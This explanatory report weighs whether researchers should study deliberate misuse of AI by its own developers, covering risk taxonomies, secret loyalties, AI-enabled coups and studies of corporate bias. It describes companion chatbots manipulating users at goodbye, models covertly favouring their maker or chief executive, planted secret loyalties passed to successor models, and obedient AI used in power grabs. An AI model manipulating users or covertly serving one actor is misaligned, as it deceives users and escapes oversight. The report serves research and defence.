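# Whether researchers should study deliberate misuse of AI by the companies that build it, and what discourages them

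## What deliberate corporate misuse of AI is, and why studying it is disputed

Deliberate corporate misuse of AI occurs when a developer designs or uses its own AI system in a way that knowingly harms other people, for the benefit of the company or its leaders. "Developer" here means a company that trains and controls an AI model, including the executives who act for it. A developer would be misusing AI in this sense if it built a chatbot to exploit its users' loneliness, or if its chief executive had engineers secretly bias a model in his favour. People disagree about whether researchers should study such cases.

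Researchers who study how AI could do harm usually work from a threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm, with what means and motive, and by what route. The threat is often an outsider, such as a fraudster who talks a chatbot into writing scam letters or a spy who steals the model. This is outsider misuse, harm that a user or thief of a model does against the developer's wishes. Authorised misuse is harmful use by people who are entitled to control the model and so break no access rule. Most deliberate corporate misuse would be authorised misuse, though a government that lawfully runs its own copy of a model could commit it too.

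Misalignment also differs from deliberate misuse, because it means that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* is a post about models that covertly serve someone. When a reader asked about models' motives, one of the post's authors distinguished what a model seeks because developers engineered it that way from what it ends up seeking without their intent. Solving misalignment would not prevent deliberate misuse, because an AI system that does exactly what its developer wants is more useful to a developer with bad aims. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought on how a few people might use AI to seize power, accordingly treats the danger as real whether or not anyone solves alignment.

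### Four states of mind

The word "deliberate" does a lot of work in the definition. Take a companion chatbot, an app that offers friendship or romance by text, and suppose that when a distressed user says goodnight it pleads with her to stay. She stays up talking and feels worse for it. At least four different histories could lie behind that reply:

- Accident: the company tested the chatbot with care, on distressed users among others, and the pleading appeared only after release, in a form that no reasonable test would have caught.
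- Negligence: the company never checked how the chatbot treats distressed users, though any competent team selling companionship to lonely people would have. Its managers do not know about the pleading. They ought to.
- Knowing indifference: an internal report tells the managers that distressed users stay an hour longer and sleep worse. Nobody at the company wanted that, but the extra hour is good for revenue and they leave the chatbot alone.
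- Intent: the managers notice that distressed users are the easiest to keep, and they tell the engineers to make the chatbot plead whenever a user sounds low.

Deliberate corporate misuse, as defined above, includes both knowing indifference and intent, because in both cases the company knows of the harm and profits from it. A stricter definition would exclude knowing indifference and count only harm that the company chose as a means to an end. Misuse in this stricter sense is also harder to prove.

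All four histories can put the same words on the user's screen. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied something close to this example. They had a language model play the user on six popular companion apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative by the researchers' coding. Some laid on guilt and some dangled a secret; in others the chatbot role-played holding the user back. The rate ran from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, while Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. In a follow-up experiment with 1,161 adults, people who received a neutral farewell stayed about 16 seconds longer, and people who heard that the chatbot had one more thing to tell them stayed about 98. The researchers traced the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, and found no role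 for enjoyment. (They did not recruit people in distress, so the effect on such users remains a guess.)

The paper is less consistent about what the companies intend and know. At one point De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms actively exploit the moment of farewell, which implies intent. In their closing questions, they leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of further training, and whether designers know how common it is. Their evidence supports this uncertainty better than it supports the claim of active exploitation. Flourish does show that a company can avoid such replies, which weakens the defence that they are unavoidable. But Flourish is a public benefit corporation that sold no premium add-ons at the time, so it probably had less to gain from long sessions. A company that was unaware of the behaviour before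 publication, but then read the paper, believed it and changed nothing, has become knowingly indifferent.

### Three scales of misuse

At the commercial scale, misuse means that a developer manipulates or misleads people for money or reputation. The pleading chatbot is an example if somebody intended its behaviour or knowingly allowed it to continue. Hidden self-promotion is another, and Finke and Casper (2026) looked for signs of it in *Corporate Loyalty*. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models score how favourable each answer was. Their measure of partiality, which can range from −1 to 1, compares how favourably a company's models discuss its own scandals with how favourably they discuss other companies' scandals, after adjusting for models, stories, prompts and judges that tend to produce higher scores.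 xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. The researchers found no such bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

These numbers are small, but no user could spot the bias in a single conversation, and a great many people use these models. Finke and Casper offer three explanations, which can overlap. A company may have trained or instructed its models to protect its name. It may have done so unintentionally, for instance by training on the writing of employees who think well of their employer. Or the model may have developed the bias on its own, which would be misalignment. Finke and Casper say their experiments do not reveal which explanation is right, so the results do not establish deliberate misuse.

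Covert misuse involves a model that secretly serves its owner while working for others. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to serve a particular person or organisation. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) lists an executive at an AI company, alongside hostile states, among those such a model might serve. The paper's abstract uses a broader definition that covers any model whose actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure, while *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone must have caused this intentionally. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of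 its own origins. Grok 4 would seem to qualify as secretly loyal under the abstract's definition even if xAI's account is true, but it qualifies under the stricter definition only if that account is false.

At the political scale, a developer's leaders use AI to seize power over a state or society. This is the extreme form of power concentration, in which a few people gain unchecked control over others. Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Its report is a forecast about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking. There is less evidence for the higher-stakes forms of misuse. Researchers have measured manipulative farewells in commercial products, but the political case still rests on argument.

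### Acting against the company and acting through it

When an employee plants a hidden instruction in a model to enrich himself, the company is one of his victims. It has every reason to catch him, and its logs and review procedures might help it do so. But if the company's leaders order the misuse, the people who run those procedures report to the culprits. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Forethought therefore asks that security against secret loyalties hold up even against senior executives.

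It can be hard to tell whether a company's leadership chose to misuse its AI or an employee acted without approval. Finke and Casper cite a statement by xAI's head of engineering that someone had modified Grok's standing instructions to exclude sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Whether that counts as deliberate corporate misuse depends on whether the leadership made the decision.

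A leader's interests can also differ from the company's. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money at once and pay off later. The models favoured the chief executive's personal incentives, even at the organisation's expense. The study attributes this to the reporting relationship between a model and its human supervisor, so loyalty to the boss may appear without anyone building it in. This conflict of interests is also a reason for the definition to mention the company "or its leaders", because an executive could turn a model against shareholders and staff as well as the public.

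### The dispute

Those who want the research done argue that the companies that train AI models are the best placed to misuse them and the least studied. A company chooses its model's training data and safeguards and decides how much outsiders may see. Kwon and colleagues call secret loyalties a neglected threat, and Forethought describes some of the most worrying implications of very advanced AI as understudied. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer who do so full time. That count covers work on power grabs by governments as well as by developers. All three sources want more such work, but a few dozen people is still very few for a problem that 80,000 Hours ranks among the most pressing in the world.

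One objection to studying deliberate misuse is that a claim about motive needs evidence like any other empirical claim. A researcher who measures a bias and then writes that the company wanted it has gone beyond the data, which is bad science however plausible the motive. Companies can end up with harmful products that nobody planned, and models can develop behaviors that nobody chose. Accusations could also make evidence harder to get, because the records that could settle the question are inside the companies. Finke and Casper themselves invite developers to study and report on their own practices, but a developer that expects an accusation has less reason to accept, or to let researchers in to look for accidents and negligence, which may well be more common. Even 80,000 Hours thinks most people should for now bear power concentration in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because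 badly executed plans could backfire. The objection about motives is strongest against verdicts on named companies and weaker against threat models, which describe what a developer could do and why it might, without accusing any company of doing it.

### Undone science

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that some people want and could use but that goes unfunded or unpursued. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) develops the idea through four case studies. It argues that elites set the agendas of public and private funders, so knowledge tends to follow the interests of privileged groups, though it insists that this is only a tendency. It also borrows a distinction between "nonknowledge", a known gap that people think worth filling, and "negative knowledge", which people think dangerous or not worth having. Research on deliberate corporate misuse is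 nonknowledge to its advocates but negative knowledge to someone who thinks it would only produce smears and make companies less willing to cooperate with researchers, so calling it "neglected" already takes a side.

Pressure on researchers sometimes explains why a literature is missing, but the gap alone doesn't show that somebody suppressed the work. One of the four case studies draws on interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they considered off limits. Formal bans explained some of the avoidance, but more often researchers had heard about a colleague being publicly rebuked and avoided similar work. The pressure frequently came from activists, especially animal rights groups, so industry is not its only source. The interviewers chose fields to show the range of such experiences, and their results don't show how common those experiences are.

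But the other cases show gaps with more ordinary causes. Campaigners against chlorinated chemicals argued that regulators could never test so many thousands of substances one by one, and Frickel and colleagues call such research "undoable". Proving a company's intent from outside may sometimes be undoable in a similar way. In British breast cancer charities, many supporters did not think it their place to tell scientists what to study. *Undone science and social movements*, a later review, notes that ordinary shifts of funding between fields also change what is known and what remains unknown. A gap can also look larger than it is when relevant work appears in another field. De Freitas and colleagues wrote about manipulative chatbots for a marketing audience, and anyone who searched only the AI safety literature could easily miss their work.

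To show suppression, then, one must find researchers who wanted to do the work, could have done it, and stopped because of pressure or the fear of it. A shortage of papers is not enough. Such researchers are hard to find because, as Frickel and colleagues observe, the chilling effect tends to happen in private, so a shortage of complaints doesn't rule out suppression.

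## How definitions of AI risk leave the developer out

Research can neglect a subject simply because the usual definitions leave it out. AI safety researchers tend to start from a list of risks and build their tests and safeguards around it. If the list covers only misuse by outsiders, researchers who follow it have little reason to ask what the developer might do.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works from a list like this. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how the company hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they picture as AI that performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the risks into four areas:

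- Misuse: a user intentionally instructs the AI system to cause harm, "against the intent of the developer".
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the AI system causes harm without realising that it will, and the developer did not intend the harm either.
- Structural risks: many people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause harm, and no change to one person's behaviour or to one system would have prevented it.

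Harm that the developer intends is not misuse, misalignment or a mistake, because all three definitions refer to harm the developer did not want. It usually isn't structural risk either, since a chief executive who orders something harmful could have prevented the harm by not giving the order. Shah and colleagues give deliberate harm by the developer no category of its own, though they say their four areas are not exhaustive, and their definitions don't suggest that developers can do no wrong.

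The definition also shapes the company's tests. To deal with misuse, DeepMind works out how somebody might cause severe harm with a model, tests whether the model has the necessary capabilities, and adds safeguards if it does. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, then plays a malicious external user and tries to get past the safeguards. The team might find a prompt that gets weapons advice out of the model, but it would not learn whether engineers would obey a chief executive who told them to bias the model, or whether anyone would find out afterwards.

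Similar wording appears elsewhere. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) has separate tables of risks for AI ethics research and AI safety research. In the ethics table, malicious use covers any human who intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, which could include a developer. The closest category in the safety table covers "external misuse" for purposes that the designers did not intend. However, the safety table also gives AI-assisted coups as an example of a risk, so safety researchers have paid some attention to powerful people.

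### Three cases

Three hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a user asks a chatbot to help him build a weapon. In the second, an engineer at the company secretly trains the model to favour her own business interests. In the third, the chief executive orders his staff to train the model to favour him in ways that its users will not notice.

DeepMind's scheme classifies the user and the engineer clearly. The engineer acts against the company's wishes, which is misuse, and if the model knowingly continues her plan after release, it is also misaligned. The chief executive is harder to classify. If "developer" means the company rather than the person who runs it, a chief executive who betrays his shareholders acts against the developer's intent. But in practice he usually decides what the company intends. The definition does not specify whose intent counts when his differs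 from the company's.

An older definition avoids this difficulty. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) considers scenarios in which an individual or organisation uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. This definition doesn't depend on what the developer wants, so it can cover misuse by the developer. Three of the paper's 26 authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, which suggests that people who work for a developer can accept a definition that includes developers. Still, the culprits named in the introduction are criminals and non-state groups, and a definition that includes companies doesn't by itself lead anyone to study them.

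This older definition is also narrower in that it requires an aim to undermine security, so it would exclude managers who merely tolerate a harmful chatbot because it earns money. Brundage and colleagues also set aside races in which companies cut corners on safety, on the grounds that nobody involved is malicious.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and codes them by cause. It records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment, when a model goes into use. A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. That definition is broad enough to include knowing indifference, since managers who keep a harmful feature for the revenue expect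 the harm.

| Case | Shah and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user seeks a weapon | Misuse | Malicious use | Human, intentional, post-deployment |
| An engineer secretly trains the model to favour herself | Misuse, and perhaps misalignment | Malicious use, if she aims to undermine others' security | Human, intentional, pre-deployment |
| A chief executive orders staff to train the model to favour him | No clear place, unless the company's intent differs from his | Malicious use, if he aims to undermine others' security | Human, intentional, pre-deployment |

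The engineer's case and the chief executive's case get the same MIT codes. (Someone else might code them differently, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested how well independent users agree.) Searching the database for intentional human acts before deployment would therefore not show how many involve a company's leaders.

The repository also sorts risks by subject, and it lists power centralisation under socioeconomic and environmental harm rather than under malicious actors and misuse. It describes power and resources gathering among groups that own powerful AI, which increases inequality, but does not specify whether anybody planned this. A reader who looked only under "misuse" would miss the heading closest in political scale to deliberate corporate misuse.

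### Two meanings of misuse

Some people who work on AI safety think the problem starts with the word "misuse", which has come to cover two different threats. One is that AI lets weak actors do harm they never could before, for example by helping terrorists make a biological weapon. The other is power concentration, in which already powerful people, such as heads of government or the chief executives of AI companies, use AI to gain far more power.

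Misuse by terrorists and power grabs by a company's own leaders need different defences. Against terrorists, a company can train its models to refuse dangerous requests or remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, but a chief executive can order a version of the model without those restrictions. Security against theft would not stop the executive either, because the misuse would be authorised. Openness might help more, because a small conspiracy is harder to hide when many people know what the company is doing. The warning against using one word for both threats rests on this difference. A company can justify its work on misuse by pointing to terrorists and then let people assume that the same work deals with power grabs, in which case too much effort would go to the less worrying threat.

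The warning goes a little too far in treating refusals as useless against executives. An ordinary model would probably refuse to help a chief executive overthrow the government, so he would need a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual safety filters. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that people inside AI companies may use or develop such versions, and that this substantially increases the potential for misuse. A company can restrict these versions with rules and required approvals, but those rules would achieve very little if anyone could talk the ordinary model out of its refusals. Refusals do far less against a leader who asks only for things that pass as normal business, such as closer monitoring of critics.

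In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that draws on research he did at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful, after which it behaves much as a misaligned system would. Ngo argues that the technical work overlaps too, because searching a model for a hidden trigger that somebody planted is a lot like searching for a model that will act against its developers in certain conditions.

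Ngo also thinks "misuse" lumps together problems with opposite solutions. If the worry is terrorists with biological weapons, releasing powerful models openly looks dangerous. But if the worry is a state's military, which will have the AI anyway, open release might help everybody else defend themselves. He prefers the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately, and he counts law-breaking corporations among them.

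Ngo's proposal would help people who draw up threat models remember to include companies, but investigators would still need to know who gave the instruction. Someone designing a system to monitor AI agents may not need to know whether a human or an AI is in charge of the coalition, but it makes a big difference to whoever has to respond. If a model favours the chief executive by accident, the company can retrain it and has good reason to. If the chief executive ordered the favouritism, asking the company to retrain the model leaves the remedy to the person who caused the problem. Ngo's category also misses commercial cases, since a company whose chatbot pleads with lonely users isn't grabbing power in any ordinary sense.

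### Executives as insiders

Some recent work does single out executives. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) name four kinds of attacker who might tamper with AI models: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. Among insiders, they write, executives "warrant particular scrutiny". If AI suddenly became much more capable, the leaders of the companies that had it might feel an unprecedented temptation to subvert it, for instance by instilling secret loyalties. Senior leaders can influence internal reviews, and they can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents.

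Their summary table, however, lists three motives for insiders: ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance. A chief executive who simply wants more power has none of these. The table also limits insiders to their own access and expertise, whereas a chief executive can draw on other people's. It gives criminal prosecution as the consequence of getting caught. Yet a footnote in the same report says that, as far as the authors know, nobody has tested whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law on computer crime, applies to authorised employees who subvert a model through legitimate access. A policymaker who read only the table would imagine a spy or a disgruntled engineer. The table probably leaves out executives because it follows the report's opening description of insiders, and the passage on executives comes later.

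The report's definition of integrity covers developers better. It requires that a model be free from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a modification that a chief executive authorises still breaks the requirement if it is kept secret from users.

Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of top threats because they think tampering with a model is less profitable than ransomware or stealing the model. That is reasonable for outside criminals, who must first break in. But a developer already has access to its own model, and one that quietly promotes its maker could be quite profitable.

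Delaney and colleagues wrote a guide for companies that report on the risks of using their own models internally. It covers both insiders, described as "employees or contractors with privileged access", and AI systems that misbehave by themselves. A chief executive would normally count as an employee, but much of the evidence they ask for is better suited to less senior staff, such as background checks before hiring, statistics on staff whom the company has flagged as a concern, and an account of how the company responded. It is hard to see who inside a company would flag its chief executive. The motives they mention are grievance, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign adversary, much as in Banerjee and Aarne's table.

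The guide also quotes the rules that such reports would satisfy. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The passage that Delaney and colleagues quote gives only one example, a model that evades oversight. A company could discuss the risk from its own executives, but the law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so the company could also leave them out. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text.

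The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies only to companies that sign it. Its glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, so the Code would cover a company that used its own model against the public. But where the Code requires protection against insider threats, its examples are AI systems that might copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. The provisions that Delaney and colleagues quote are broad enough to cover a company's leaders, but none of them mentions leaders, so a regulator would have to think to ask about them.

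### What the counts can show

Nobody has directly counted how much attention deliberate corporate misuse gets. The nearest figures come from the MIT repository, where 38% of risks have human causes and 35% have intentional ones. Risks after deployment make up 62%, and those before it only 13%. Slattery and colleagues suggest that this emphasis could lead people to overlook threats from the development of AI. The 13% would include deliberately biasing a model in training, but also innocent errors in the training data. These figures are also shares of entries on lists, so they are a poor measure of how much research each kind of risk receives.

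In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers describe with those that researchers describe and with harms in the news. To find the developers' risks, they downloaded about 461,000 model cards, short documents that describe a model and its limits, from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections were empty templates or copies of one another. They used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to extract the risks and sort them into the repository's subject categories. Its sorting matched a human's on 84% of a sample of 50. The researchers' risks came from an earlier edition of the repository, which listed 967, and the harms came from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports.

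Malicious actors and misuse made up over 22% of the recorded incidents, 17% of the researchers' risks and 4% of the developers'. The 4% does not prove that developers ignore their own misdeeds, because the category covers anyone who uses AI maliciously. Most of the incidents in it are frauds, scams and targeted manipulation, such as deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants out of their savings. "Developers" here means anybody who posts a model card, including individuals as well as large companies, and the 4% counts copied text every time it appears. News coverage is also skewed towards scams, because their victims complain, while people harmed by a bias hidden in a model may never notice it.

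Power centralisation is closer to the subject of developer misuse. It accounts for about 4% of the researchers' risks and at most 0.3% of the developers'. The gap is large, but a model card describes a single model, so its author would probably not think to list the balance of economic power among the model's limitations.

Experts do worry about power when somebody asks them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put the repository's 24 types of risk to 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The average estimates for the following five years were:

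| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | Chance with practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

When the experts chose their three greatest worries, 23.5% of them included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks got more votes.

The estimates are averages of expert opinion, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating them as real-world frequencies. For power centralisation with no new safeguards, the 95% interval runs from 12% to 25%. The estimates also don't isolate deliberate misuse. The experts saw the repository's description of power centralisation, so an expert who thinks ordinary market success will make a few companies far too rich could rate it as highly as one who expects a coup. Competition can likewise end in disaster even if every company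 means well, because each is afraid of falling behind.

For nearly all the risks, the experts also gave developers of general-purpose AI a high or primary share of responsibility, alongside governments and regulators. The study's definition of responsibility combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a causal part in the harm. A high score could therefore mean that developers are best able to fix a problem or that they are causing it. A study of deliberate corporate misuse would need separate questions about each.

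### Should a company's plan cover its own leaders?

A company can reply that it is fair for its safety plan to cover only what the company can prevent. Few people would believe a plan to guard against the chief executive if the chief executive had signed it. DeepMind's paper partly supports this reply. Shah and colleagues grouped risks by which safeguards would work against them, and left structural risks out of scope because those are much harder for a developer to address and often need new norms or institutions. They also say that governance is at least as important as the technical work they describe. On this view, boards, courts and legislatures should guard against a developer's leaders, and the developer's own plan can be limited to risks from other people.

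The reply is right that a company's promise to behave well gives little assurance. It is less convincing about what the company can prevent, because leaders can bind themselves in advance, while they have no wish to do wrong. A company can require several people to approve any sensitive change to a model, keep logs that nobody can alter, and train its models to refuse clearly harmful orders even from authorised staff. Each of these measures appears in work by Delaney and colleagues or by Banerjee and Aarne, as a defence against insiders in general. DeepMind itself wants to limit how many people can access a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without anyone else's agreement, which would hinder executives as well as spies.

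DeepMind plans for the possibility that its alignment work fails and training produces a misaligned model. It intends to treat such a model as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring. It isn't obvious why a company that can prepare for this can't also prepare for its own management misusing AI.

Such rules face the problem that 80,000 Hours raised, that people in authority might remove safeguards they find inconvenient. But a chief executive would need time to replace the colleagues whose approval he needs, or to declare an emergency and suspend the rules, and other people would see him do it. If a regulator or an outside auditor also held copies of the logs, he could not do it quietly. A company can therefore make misuse by its leaders slower and easier to notice, but can't rule it out. Safeguards against hackers have the same limits, and companies still include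 them in their safety plans.

Even if the reply succeeded, it would excuse only companies. Legislators and independent researchers don't have to confine themselves to what a developer can prevent, so it makes very little sense for them to define misuse as something done against the developer's wishes, though that limit made some sense in a company's own plan.

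## The case for and against doing the research

Researchers could define misuse broadly enough to include developers and still decide that the subject isn't worth their time. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest argument for studying it, which concerns misuse on a political scale, in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. They start from the fact that a dictator needs soldiers, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and falls if enough of them refuse to cooperate.

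### Replacing the people who could refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could remove this check, because a leader could use AI systems that obey only him in place of people who might refuse. They imagine a military that rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some situations the robots will obey an illegal order. Their company example is less dramatic and perhaps more plausible. An AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits too, but management argues successfully that these would hurt productivity. The company's leaders now have a workforce that will do unethical things as long as they are legal, which might include building a secret loyalty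 into the next model.

Secret loyalties matter more to a company's leaders than to a president. A president can claim openly that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, but a chief executive has no such claim and would have to hide what he was doing. Forethought describes a scenario in which no other human has to know. The chief executive tells obedient AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models help design their successors and pass the loyalty on, until some of the successors control military equipment.

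Leaders could also keep the best AI to themselves. A chief executive might restrict the strongest models to a few colleagues, citing security, and if AI had already taken over AI research, the company might be far ahead of everyone else. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated that a leader who diverted 1% of the computing power used to develop such systems would have the equivalent of a million very clever people working out how to seize power. Outsiders who suspected a secret loyalty would have only weaker AI to help them find it.

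The plotters wouldn't need the whole army to change sides, since small forces have carried out successful coups while the rest of the military stood by. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson said that 10% of military AI systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing.

In April 2025 the authors wrote that all this would require AI far more capable than the systems of the time, though they noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. The AI wouldn't need to be aligned, since a leader who wrongly believed his AI systems were loyal could still use them to stage a coup and lose power to them later.

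On AXRP, Davidson named several weak points that a coup by a company has and a coup by a president doesn't. If anyone kept a copy of the model, a better test might expose its hidden loyalty to the company five years later. Armed forces would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and a company might find it very hard to build its control into all of them while contractors and military security staff inspected the designs. A president would be less at risk of exposure because he would act openly and say that he was entitled to. The argument therefore supports studying heads of state at least as strongly as studying developers.

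Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he finds it more realistic for a chief executive to gain power gradually by following his incentives than to plan a coup from the start. This makes the threat easier to believe, but also makes it harder to say when the misuse becomes deliberate.

### The appeal to technical researchers

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues ask more narrowly that technical AI researchers prioritise secret loyalties. They reason that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with an open loyalty, such as one the company has written into a published specification. A secret loyalty is designed to escape all three, so they conclude that the defence has to be technical. They also see an advantage over the search for accidental misalignment, because a secret loyalty serves particular people and testers can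 look for favouritism towards them. Small demonstrations of secret loyalties already exist.

Their conclusion is a little too strong, because people can uncover a secret loyalty without examining the model. An engineer might report the order to create it, or an investigator might find that order in the logs. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by the same group, recommends rules about staff and contracts. Developers would trust nobody by default with access to training, including executives, and governments would buy AI from several suppliers. But a court or regulator that suspects a secret loyalty needs someone to test the model for it, and only technical researchers can do that.

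On AXRP, Davidson described the research he would most like to see. One team would tamper with a model's training while another tried to detect it, and the researchers would vary each team's access. The aim is to learn under what conditions the defenders reliably win, so that companies can create those conditions in their own training. Earlier experiments on hidden aims mostly illustrated how a model might go wrong by accident. Someone who plants a loyalty on purpose can also help the model pass the tests, so defences that work against accidents may not be enough.

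### What a made-up 10% is good for

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson said 10%, but called the number "very made up". He gave about the same figure for a takeover by AI itself.

He explained the number by saying which parts he finds likely and which he doubts. He thinks it fairly likely that only a few companies will build AI far more capable than any human, that their chief executives will face few effective checks, and that they will use AI to gain somewhat more influence. He cited Elon Musk's hold over Grok as an early example. He is less sure that a leader would ever do something as egregious as ordering that an AI be given a secret loyalty, that society would still lack checks by then, or that the plan would work. He suggested that there might be two such uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40%.

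If the two doubtful steps each have a 40% chance, their combined chance is 16%. For the overall estimate to be 10%, the parts that Davidson finds likely would need a combined chance of about 63%. At 20% each, the two doubtful steps would have a combined chance of only 4%, and at 50% each, 25%. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these inputs. The steps also aren't independent, since a leader is more likely to attempt a coup if he has good reason to expect success, so the second figure has to be the chance of success given an attempt.

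It is also unclear what Davidson's 10% covers. It includes coups by heads of state as well as by companies, and while explaining it he wondered whether he should add the two routes and give a higher figure. If the routes were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one coup would be 19%. His answer doesn't show how much of the risk comes from developers. He also gave no period, so the estimate could refer to the next ten years or the next hundred.

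Even a rough estimate like this can justify research. If the chance of losing American democracy is between 4% and 25%, or even just 1%, it would be very strange for nobody to study it, and the salaries of a few dozen researchers would be a small expense. But the estimate doesn't show that coups deserve more attention than misaligned AI, since Davidson's figures for the two are about equal and equally rough, and it isn't evidence against any particular company.

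The argument from a 10% risk also leaves out how the research would change that risk. Lowering the risk by a tenth would bring it from 10% to 9%, but if the research gave people ideas and raised the risk by a tenth, it would be 11%. In that case, a higher starting estimate would make the research look worse. The case for the research therefore depends at least as much on whether it helps or backfires as on the 10% estimate.

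### A few dozen people

80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, at a handful of organisations. As of September 2025, it knew of only one public grant round for this work, worth $4 million, though it said more money was available privately. Nobody seems to have published a newer count.

The group later posted the secret loyalties agenda, on 13 May 2026, and Kwon's author page lists ten names on it. But the field still seems to depend on chance meetings. *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* describes how a researcher with a plan for a six-week pilot contacted Forethought, which happened to be looking for someone to do technical work on the same subject.

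The main calls for this research also come from overlapping groups of people. Davidson co-wrote the coup report, gave both interviews and co-wrote the agenda with nine others. Hadshar co-wrote the coup report and wrote the 80,000 Hours profile. Forethought, 80,000 Hours and Kwon and colleagues all say the subject is neglected, but because of this overlap their agreement is closer to one opinion than to three. This doesn't make them wrong, but it means few people outside the group have checked its reasoning in print.

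### Objections to detailed attack scenarios

Some objections apply mainly to researchers who write out in detail how somebody might seize power. The most obvious, which 80,000 Hours itself raises, is that these researchers could give ideas to the people they are worried about.

The worry that published research could help someone misuse AI is less serious when that person heads an AI company. Company heads know more about their own systems than an outside researcher does, and one with the AI workforce that Davidson describes could have it draw up the plan. A published method would be more useful to a junior employee or a foreign agency. However, a company head might read about a possibility that hadn't occurred to him, and leaving out the technical details wouldn't prevent that.

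80,000 Hours replies that researchers can choose work that is hard to misuse. An audit or a transparency measure is less useful to somebody who wants power than a detailed threat model. Answering a reader of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, one of its authors similarly suggested that researchers could build prototypes of secretly loyal models and publish what they learn without describing how they made them. The author wants defences to be mature by the time anyone attempts to build such a model for real use. Other researchers can't repeat the experiments from scratch without the method, but the agenda partly addresses this by proposing that researchers share the prototypes under agreed disclosure rules.

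Davidson, however, asked AXRP listeners for more detailed threat modelling, which 80,000 Hours considers easier to misuse. They disagree less than this suggests, because threat modelling covers very different questions. Davidson asks who would have legal authority over the purchase of military AI, and the answer would help legislators much more than plotters. Davidson also asks how hard it would be to train a secret loyalty without detection, and a full answer could help a plotter a good deal.

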